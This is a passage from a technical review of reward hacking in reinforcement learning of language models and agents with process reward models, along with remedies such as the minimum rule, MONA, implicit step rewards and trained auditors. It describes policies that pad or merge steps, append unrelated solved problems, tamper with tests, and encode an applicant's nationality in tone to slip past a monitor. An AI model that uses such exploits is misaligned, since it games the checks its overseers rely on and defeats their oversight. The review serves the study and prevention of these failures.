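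In mathematics, the policy decides where one step ends and the next begins, so splitting a step takes only a few extra words. An agent has less freedom because each of its steps is a turn. The refund agent could still look up the order's price, delivery date and payment method in three separate calls. It could also merge steps if the environment allows several calls per turn, as Ma and colleagues allowed in their tests with many tools.

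### A penalty on late tool calls

The main example involving an agent is the search agent that Ma and colleagues trained with GRPO, using five attempts per question and scores from their reward model, TRM. TRM tended to give later calls lower scores. They attribute this to cascading errors, since a poor first search gives the agent a poor basis for the second. The low scores may therefore be accurate.

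GRPO, the method from *DeepSeekMath*, pools all the step scores in a group of attempts before normalising them, so it compares third calls with first calls. If the first three calls typically score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.67, and a typical third call gets a negative normalised score.

| Call | Typical score | Minus the pooled mean | Minus the mean for the same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | +0.23 | 0 |
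| Second | 0.7 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Third | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0 |

With pooling, a typical third call gets a penalty simply for being third. The penalty also reaches the earlier calls, because each one's advantage includes the normalised scores of the calls that follow. Without discounting, an attempt that stops after two calls has a total of +0.27, while an attempt that makes all three has a total of 0. (GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.)

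Ma and colleagues instead normalised each turn separately, comparing first calls with first calls and third calls with third calls:

r̂_i = (r_i − mean(R_i)) / std(R_i)

where R_i contains the scores for call i from every attempt that got that far. A third call with a score of 0.5 now earns a positive advantage because it beats the usual 0.4.

| Normalisation | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
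| All calls together | 2.36 | 41.18 |
| Each turn separately | 2.72 | 42.47 |

The caption of the search-count table gives PPO as the training algorithm, but the accompanying text discusses GRPO. The PPO label is probably a mistake, since PPO doesn't compare attempts within a group.

Ma and colleagues call the preference for fewer searches reward hacking. The name fits the mechanism, because the policy could improve its normalised score by stopping early. But the policy lost only 1.3 points while making 13% fewer searches, which a developer who pays for each search might welcome. It also cut searches most where extra ones were probably least useful, by about half a search on the three benchmarks of general questions, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 on the four that require combining several facts. Evidence that the step reward rose as accuracy fell would better support the name.

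The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. In the main results, the outcome reward alone scored 42.33 and TRM with turn-by-turn normalisation scored 43.49, a point higher than the same method scored in this comparison. If one method's accuracy can differ by a point between runs or settings, a gap of 1.3 points is weak evidence. If the figures are taken at face value, TRM with pooled normalisation did worse than the outcome reward alone, and TRM with separate normalisation beat it by only 0.14 in this comparison.

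The small effect may be due to the small weight on TRM's scores, which was 0.01 in the main GRPO runs. In the example above, the difference between stopping after two calls and making a third is about 1.3 after division by the standard deviation, or 0.013 after weighting, compared with a difference of 2 between a right and a wrong answer in an evenly split group. Step scores matter most when all five attempts succeed or all fail, because the outcome part of the advantage is then zero.

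Normalising by turn also has weaknesses. If only two attempts reach a fourth call, with scores of 0.41 and 0.40, the normalised scores are +1 and −1 despite the tiny difference. If every attempt makes an equally pointless third call, none gets a penalty for it. Calls at the same position may also serve different purposes, since one attempt's second search may correct a misspelt name while another's looks up a new fact.

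### Paying for every good query

The runs in which Ma and colleagues rewarded only the quality of each query had the opposite effect and led to extra searches.

These runs used PPO and added the scores without subtracting a mean. Each search earned a reward of 0.05 times its score, and a correct answer earned 1. Without discounting, a perfectly worded but unnecessary search therefore raised the expected reward as long as it lowered the chance of a correct answer by less than five percentage points.

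The policy also stopped adapting its number of searches to the question. When the reward used quality marks alone, it averaged between 3.93 and 3.99 searches on each of the seven benchmarks. When the reward also required each search to be necessary, the average ranged from 2.37 on the easier questions to 3.35 on the harder ones. The limit was five rounds, and the final answer may have used one of them, so the policy trained on quality alone was probably searching almost as often as it could.

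### Three exploits in mathematics

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw much larger effects in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using 16 solutions per problem. Their critic, a 14-billion-parameter PRM, wrote a judgement on each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning these assessments into a reward, and the policy found a different exploit for each weakness.

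**Appending a solved problem.** The simplest reward was the critic's final verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the policy was getting the maximum reward while its accuracy fell almost to zero. It had learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, the policy was asked how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the critic accepted the response. With a critic that gave only a verdict, without judging the steps, the same kind of collapse didn't happen until about step 400.

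The critic may have judged the added problem accurately, but the scoring wrongly counted that problem as part of the solution. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to a response unless it had exactly one answer section, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. With these format rules and a critic that explained its judgement of each step, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 43.9%.

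**Inflating the number of steps.** Another reward gave some weight to the share of correct steps:

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k of the n steps are correct and y is the verdict. The policy began to break simple operations into many steps. At training step 80 it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and at step 270 it took 39 for the same problem. The longer solution even added a slip, listing 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before ruling it out.

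Under GRPO, inflating the step count can earn a large advantage even though it barely raises the reward. With one faulty step, going from 18 correct steps out of 19 to 38 out of 39 raises the reward by only 0.011, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group. If all 16 solutions get the same verdict and half of them are inflated in this way, the inflated ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, which is as large as the advantage for a right answer when half the group is wrong.

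*Selective Advantage*, a method meant to use the step judgements more carefully, also led to inflation. It rewards only the correct steps of solutions with above-average verdicts and penalises only the incorrect steps of the others. The critic missed many mistakes in long solutions, so a rejected 40-step solution might get a penalty on only one step.

A third reward, Global Step-Reward, gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution, and normalised these scores across all solutions in the group. The policy began putting its whole solution into one step, which earned 1/1 = 1.

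Even with this division, merging steps produces a gain because the scores are then normalised. Before normalisation, ten correct steps at 0.1 add up to 1, the same as a single correct step. Suppose 16 solutions are all correct and accurately scored, 15 with ten correct steps each and one with its work merged into a single correct step. Of the 151 step scores, 150 are 0.1 and one is 1. After normalisation, the single step gets +12.2 and each of the others gets −0.08, so the opening of a ten-step solution gets about −0.8 in total. Even after the method weights these step advantages by 0.2, the merged solution comes out ahead by about 2.6.

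The merging, and the inflation under Selective Advantage, occurred in runs without what Rahman and colleagues call step penalties. They don't give a formula for these penalties, so the remedy is hard to assess. Their final comparison, on three benchmarks, presumably used the penalties. Selective Advantage reached 44.0% and was the only one of the three ways of counting steps that clearly beat using the verdict alone, which reached 41.1%. Global Step-Reward reached 41.2%, and the formula based on the share of correct steps did worst.

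Similar padding can occur without steps or tools. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained a model to compare two responses and criticize them. It first rewarded the model for recall, the share of a human reviewer's points that the model also raised. The model wrote far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. The reward was then changed to F1, which also depends on the share of the model's criticisms that match the reviewer's. If the reviewer makes three points, a list of 30 criticisms that includes all three has a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.18.

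After longer training, the model began to repeat criticisms verbatim. This can raise the score for the same reason that splitting steps can. If one of three criticisms matches, the share of matches is 33%, but writing the matching one eight times raises it to 80% (eight of ten), unless the scorer ignores duplicates. The researchers then instructed the language model that compares the criticisms to check for repetition first.

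### Why adding up scores can reward preparation

*Stop Summation* identifies summing as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Its experiments also used mathematics, with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. The paper gives the scores for a nine-step solution from one training run. The first three steps only prepare for the solution, the other six attempt it, and the PRM gives negative scores to the incorrect ones.

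| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step to the end | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Ignoring the baseline and the KL penalty, training on the sums makes the three preparatory steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely. The PRM correctly penalised the faulty steps and not the preparation, but the policy still learns to prepare and never solve anything.

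The paper's alternative, the *minimum rule*, scores a solution by its worst step. That step and all earlier steps get the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. In this example, the rule makes the first seven steps less likely, much as a wrong final answer would under an outcome reward. A sum can grow with the number of steps, but under the minimum rule the value can't exceed the highest possible score for a single step, so adding high-scoring steps doesn't raise it.

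In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation that multiplies each score by a weight:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T)

It then sums the new scores as usual. The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to the lowest score. At 0.1, the value used in training, the first five steps in the table would get about −0.66, the next two −0.58 and the last two −0.01.

With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed at training step 25. By step 80 its average on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this collapse. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

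| Training reward | Average on five benchmarks | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores, minimum rule | 48.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, plus correct answers on 10% of problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

(The paper gives 49.3 for the third row, but that row's five scores average 48.3.) The mixed reward's lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a competition set where scores move in 2.5-point jumps, which implies 40 problems. Without that set, the three trained policies are within a point of each other. Training with the step scores did, however, reach the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps. All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

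The trouble comes from summing raw scores, since potential-based bonuses would cancel.

### What the minimum rule leaves open

With step scores as the only reward, the policy under the minimum rule still began hacking later, at about training step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and *Stop Summation* reports the same problem in every run that relied only on the PRM. The policy had begun to give empty or irrelevant replies, which the minimum rule does not discourage. If each step had an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution would have a 65% chance of containing at least one, compared with 10% for a one-step reply. The run by Tiwari and colleagues that ended in one-sentence answers also used the lowest step score as its reward.

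Rewarding correct answers on 10% of the problems prevented this under the minimum rule. With a different policy and doubled step rewards, however, the mixed reward failed. The policy produced long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such responses no reward didn't help much, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

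The policy also exploited the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. In one version, the baseline was the average score per step in the other solutions, and training subtracted it once for every remaining step. If that average is 0.06, a ten-step solution with a total of 0.6 gets 0.6 − 10 × 0.06 = 0, while a one-step solution with the same total gets 0.54. The policy learned to write one very long step. Subtracting the same amount from every token, regardless of the number of steps, removed this incentive.

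The minimum rule may suit agents less well than mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. Suppose the refund agent searches under the wrong email address, finds nothing, and then finds the order by phone number. If the critic gives the first search the lowest score, the rule assigns that score to the search and every step before it, with no credit for the recovery. Training could then discourage the exploration an agent needs to find the order.

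## Experiments with remedies

Using the lowest step score instead of the sum, or normalising each turn separately, removes some exploits of how step scores are counted. Neither change corrects a critic that overrates a step. Researchers have tried to address that problem by updating the critic, limiting the influence of its scores, shortening the horizon over which the policy optimises, and training a second model to spot exploits. Most of the experiments measured success rates, and few measured hacking directly.

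### Retraining the PRM as the policy changes

Choudhury's AgentPRM retrains the PRM each round on the latest policy's attempts and uses a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves between rounds.

Suppose the refund agent learns in one round to write "I have verified this order" without verifying anything. The next round's data will contain many attempts with that sentence, some of which end in wrong refunds, so the PRM's score for the sentence should fall. This works only if the outcome check catches the wrong refunds.

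Choudhury reports that the success rate levelled off within each round because the policy over-optimised the PRM, and that retraining the PRM allowed further gains. The rise in success over three rounds is consistent with this, but later PRMs also learned from more successful attempts and the policy had more training in total, either of which could also explain the rise. The first round stopped after 400 training steps, about when success began to fall in the run where the policy hacked its PRM, so the rounds may have ended before much damage occurred. A cleaner test would train two policies for the same number of updates, one against the original PRM and one against a retrained PRM.

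Changing a PRM can also replace one exploit with another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy trained only on a supervised PRM's scores learned to give empty or nonsensical answers. The researchers then trained another PRM on the solutions in PRM800K, using labels from their unsupervised PRM instead of the human labels. With this PRM, the policy stopped giving empty answers but began to put its full solution into one long step.

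*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a similar shift under a reward with three families of exploits. When the researchers blocked two of them, hacking concentrated on the third. A correct reward suppressed the hacking, but the hacking returned quickly when the policy was exposed to the flawed reward again. Developers who repair a PRM may therefore get better results by restarting from an earlier policy than by continuing with the one that learned the exploit.

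### Step scores from two language models

Retraining a PRM usually requires new step labels, which are expensive. *Implicit* step rewards avoid this because they come from a model trained only on outcomes. Xia and colleagues' model, which chose among finished attempts, was trained this way. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) described the method for mathematics and found that also training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement.

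The method starts with a reward for a complete response *y*:

r(*y*) = β · log [π_φ(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)]

Here π_φ is the language model that serves as the PRM, π_ref is a reference model, and β is a scaling factor. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum:

r(*y*) = Σ β · log [π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)]

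Each term is the score for one token, and adding the terms within a step gives the step's score. Training adjusts π_φ so that the total predicts the outcome. With *o* equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, it minimises

−[*o* log σ(r(*y*)) + (1 − *o*) log(1 − σ(r(*y*)))]

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

It may seem odd that the parts carry information when training only constrains the total. The reason is that the running total up to any point equals

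β · log E[exp(r(*y*) / β)]

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might continue. (The ratio π_φ/π_ref for a prefix is the average of the same ratio over the reference model's continuations, because the probabilities under π_φ must sum to one.) The running total is therefore a kind of value, and a step's score is the change in that value, much like progress. The average leans towards the best continuations, especially when β is small, so it shares some of the optimism of labels that take the maximum over a search tree.

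The step scores in a complete response add up to r(*y*) regardless of the number of steps. Splitting a step in two therefore doesn't increase the total reward, as long as training uses the raw sum.

### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these token scores in a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. The policy and the process reward model (PRM) start as copies of the same model. In each training step, the policy writes several answers to each question, a program grades them, and the PRM is updated using the grades. The policy then trains on the sum of two advantages, one from the token scores and one from the grades. This keeps the PRM learning from the current policy's answers without step labels or extra rollouts.

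The comparison run used only the grades. Its method, RLOO, takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same question. The table gives averages over five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.8 |
| Grades only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

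PRIME matched the comparison run's result in a third of the training steps. Cui and colleagues report that updating the PRM during training was key to the method's success, and claim that it fundamentally mitigates reward hacking. The table supports only the weaker claim that step scores helped for at least 592 steps without an obvious collapse. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed when it was trained with rewards from a fixed PRM and for correct answers.

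PRIME subtracts an average token score at every remaining token, so it doesn't keep the raw sum. A similar baseline in *Stop Summation* led a policy to write one very long step. PRIME's unit is the token, so a policy gains nothing by merging steps, but the length of an answer can still affect its advantage.

Faults in the grading also carry over to implicit scores. In *Stop Summation*, a policy produced repetitive text that the answer checker marked as correct, although Cui and colleagues treat an exact match with the known answer as an unhackable reward. An implicit PRM trained on such grades would learn to reward the repetition at every token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) argues that implicit rewards still need to be more faithful as step-level supervision.

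### iStar: implicit rewards for agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. Their method, iStar, scores a whole turn, including the agent's reasoning and its action, as

r(*a*) = β · log [π_φ(*a* | history) / π_old(*a* | history)]

where π_old is the latest snapshot of the policy. The PRM trains on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and the loss is

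−log σ(R⁺ − R⁻)

where R⁺ and R⁻ are the summed step scores of the better and the worse attempt. Only the agent's own tokens count, so the PRM gets no credit for predicting what a tool will return.

Suppose one refund attempt checks the rules and succeeds, while another pays immediately and fails. Training on such pairs might raise the PRM's probability of checking to 60%, up from the policy's 40%. Before scaling by β, the reward is then log(0.6/0.4) = +0.41 for checking and log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for paying immediately.

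iStar normalises the step scores across a group of attempts and adds them to the advantage from the outcome. Each turn gets only its own step score, not the sum of later ones. This avoids the accumulation that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, blames for amplifying a PRM's errors and letting a policy exploit overrated steps.

The agents worked in WebShop and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which they push boxes onto targets and a bad push may be irreversible. The results below are averages over three runs with 7-billion-parameter models. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken from identical states.

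| Training | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| Outcomes only (RLOO) | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| PRIME | 81.5% | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on VisualSokoban is more convincing, because it is several times the variation there.

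A third environment, SOTOPIA, has agents pursue private goals in conversation, and GPT-4o rates their success from 0 to 10. In hard scenarios, iStar raised the score of the better of the two policies from 7.92 to 8.06 when the policy talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are about 2% and 7% of the starting scores, though the paper reports them as 14% and 48%.

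The evidence that iStar prevents hacking is indirect. Step rewards and outcome rewards rose together during training, and attempts became shorter without succeeding less often. In Choudhury's run, by contrast, step scores rose while success fell. But iStar's scores compare two models that both keep changing, so changes in them over time are less informative than changes in a fixed PRM's scores.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried adding the step scores to the outcome reward before computing advantages. This merged version had a success rate of 81.3% on WebShop, compared with 89.1% for the standard version and 76.6% for outcomes alone. They conclude that computing the advantages separately helps to prevent "speculative reward exploitation". However, each figure comes from a single run. The merged version also still beat outcomes alone, so its reward may just have been a less effective signal,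 rather than one the policy exploited. The main comparison uses each method's best validation score, which would hide a later collapse.

### Making step rewards depend on the result

A simpler safeguard is to count step scores only when the attempt succeeds. Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, works this way. A basic version of the rule gives an attempt the reward

*y* · (1 + *w* · *s*)

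where *y* is 1 for a verified success and 0 otherwise, *s* is the mean step score and *w* is its weight. An agent that greets the customer politely and then stops gets 0, however highly the critic rates the greeting. The rule also stops a policy from trading a correct result for better step scores.

A policy can still pad successful attempts, especially when every attempt in a GRPO group succeeds and only the step scores distinguish them. For example, it could split one correct step into three to dilute the effect of a clumsy one.

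Gating also discards much of the information that step scores are meant to provide. Correct steps in failed attempts would earn no credit, and the policy would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. iStar is less strict. If a failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −1 and one of its turns has a step advantage of +1.5, training still makes that turn more likely.

Another option is to keep the step scores but give them little weight. Ma and colleagues used weights of 0.05 with PPO and 0.01 with GRPO. Their search agent could make at most five calls, so under PPO an attempt with perfect calls and a wrong answer could score no more than 0.25, compared with 1 for a right answer. A fixed weight gives less protection as attempts get longer. At a weight of 0.05, 30 perfect calls would total 1.5, and the weight would have to be under 0.033 to keep that total below 1.

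This may be why Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed even though correct answers had the larger weight. But giving the step scores too small a weight limits what they can contribute, as Ma and colleagues found with PPO.

Both safeguards depend on a reliable outcome check. If nobody can verify the result, a gated step reward is never given, and a step reward with a small weight has no outcome reward to outweigh it. A learned judge can replace the missing check, but any attempt that fools the judge then earns the step rewards as well. The coding agent in *SWE-World* fooled such a judge with short, invalid submissions.

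Checking a sample of attempts is a compromise. In *Stop Summation*, rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented a late collapse with one policy but not another. The refund agent's developer could audit a tenth of the payments against the shop's accounts, but the critic alone would still determine the rewards for the rest.

### Optimising one step at a time

The split refund poses a different problem, because the first €60 payment leads to a high reward only when the second one follows. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high reward, none of which is sufficient alone. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes how training assigns rewards so that the agent doesn't benefit from such strategies.

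Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. A person, a prompted model or a trained reward model can play this role.

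Suppose the agent's outcome reward depends on the customer receiving the full €120. Ordinary training gives the first €60 payment some of the credit for the completed refund, whereas MONA gives it only the overseer's rating of a €60 payment for a €120 mixer. The overseer has little reason to rate that payment above asking a manager for approval, so training gives the agent no reason to set up a split refund.

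If the agent has already paid €60, however, and the overseer overlooks that payment and approves another €60, the mistake concerns a single step, so MONA's update would reinforce the second payment just as ordinary training would. MONA would also not discourage the one-sentence mathematics answers, which earned the maximum reward within a single step.

#### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning under identical rewards. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and had only two steps.

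**Writing tests and code.** The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem, and this rating had a tenth of the weight of the code reward. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The model tried the exploit during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The result held across ten runs of each method.

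In the loan-review experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. In one example, it summarised identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but did not affect the score of the model trained with MONA.

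In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box. An agent that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't. With noise added to the approval scores, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

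These results also suggest that step rewards alone don't prevent hacking. The ordinary agents received the same step rewards but hacked because later rewards still influenced earlier actions.

#### Where the approval comes from

The approval score must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in which a frozen copy of the policy finished the episode and its result became the approval score. The trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions reflected it.

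This is a problem for PRMs trained on rollout labels, because those labels reward any step that helps the completer get a high final reward. Like MONA, AgentPRM scores each action once and doesn't add up later scores, but its scores estimate eventual outcomes. If the first half of a split refund often leads to a high final reward, AgentPRM will score it highly. Labels from a judge with no hindsight, like those in Fan and colleagues' scheme, fit MONA better.

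#### The loss of capability

Along with bad strategies, MONA gives up good ones whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a famous move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rejected the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

MONA can in theory find the best policy if the approval scores are ideal. If the scores reflect how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert. In practice, how much reward MONA loses depends on how far the overseer falls short of the ideal. In the loan task, the MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, so it lost only reward that the designers didn't want it to earn. The experiments contain no case in which MONA missed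 a surprising but legitimate strategy, so they provide little evidence of how much reward it would lose in such cases.

Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They also recommended keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The method is weaker if a policy can merge several tool calls into one turn, because a multi-step exploit may then fit inside a single step.

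### Training a model to catch exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for exploits before the main training begins. A language model called the Hacker trains to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, which keeps learning from the Hacker's latest responses.

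The Auditor then supervises the training of a separate policy, which receives

R · A^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate and γ controls the severity. With γ at 2, a response that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one rated 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula suits scores that are never negative, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.

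The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Gamed solutions tamper with the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. The fourth column shows results when the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses instead of using the Auditor.

| Measure | Before training | PPO | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
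|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gamed code solutions | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code passing held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced every kind of hacking more than retraining the reward model did, without lowering code quality. Gaming was still almost five times as common as before training.

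Auditors were worse at detecting kinds of exploit they had not been trained on. A common measure of detection is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. Guessing gives 0.5. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other. When only the training or only the test involved code gaming, AUC fell to 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor may therefore miss a kind of exploit that its Hacker never found.

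Beigi and colleagues tested reward models trained on people's preferences between whole responses, but not PRMs or multi-turn agents. Their method could in principle score each step's activations, but a developer would need examples of exploited steps and access to the PRM's internals. The Auditor also requires a fixed reward model, so retraining the PRM as the policy changes could require a new Auditor each time.

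### Trial training runs

A developer can also look for exploits by training a small policy on the PRM's scores before relying on the PRM. Tiwari and colleagues treat this as a separate test of robustness, after tests with edited solutions and optimised token strings. The developer tracks both the PRM's reward and the true success rate, which should rise together if the PRM is suitable.

The results support testing a PRM with a trial training run, because the Qwen PRM resisted the token search but not a policy that trained on its scores. A trial also tests the aggregation rule and the normalisation, which fixed-trajectory benchmarks often leave out.

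The trial must measure true success, because Choudhury tried to detect over-optimisation with several PRMs and failed when all their scores rose together. For the refund agent, the trial could use a simulated shop with invented orders, where a program can check every payment. The developer should also read some high-scoring attempts and track the number and length of the steps, since padding may appear before success falls.

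A trial that shows no gaming is weaker evidence than one that does, because some of the collapses in mathematics came only after the step scores had seemed harmless for a while. A trial should therefore last at least as long as the planned training. Even then, a more capable policy may find exploits that a small one can't.

### Remedies and the exploits they address

The table includes the two changes to the counting rule for comparison.

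| Remedy | Exploit it addresses | Exploit it leaves open | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum instead of sum | Padding with high-scoring steps | Empty or one-step answers | Mathematics |
| Normalising each turn separately | Avoiding later tool calls | Pointless calls that every attempt makes | Search agents |
| Retraining the PRM each round | Overrated actions that show up as failures in new attempts | Exploits that develop within a round or pass the outcome check | Text-game agents |
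| Implicit step rewards | Exploits of an outdated PRM | Anything that fools the outcome check | Mathematics, code, and agents in shopping, puzzles and conversation |
| Step rewards only after success | Failed attempts with high step scores | Padding in successful attempts | Code |
| Small weight on step scores | Giving up a correct result for step rewards | Long attempts, and groups with equal outcomes | Search and Python agents |
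| MONA | Early steps that set up a later exploit | Exploits within one step | Two-step language-model tasks and a grid world |
| Trained Auditor | Exploits similar to the Hacker's | New kinds of exploit | Reward models for whole responses |
| Trial training run | Reveals exploits that a small policy finds | Exploits that take longer or need a stronger policy | Mathematics |
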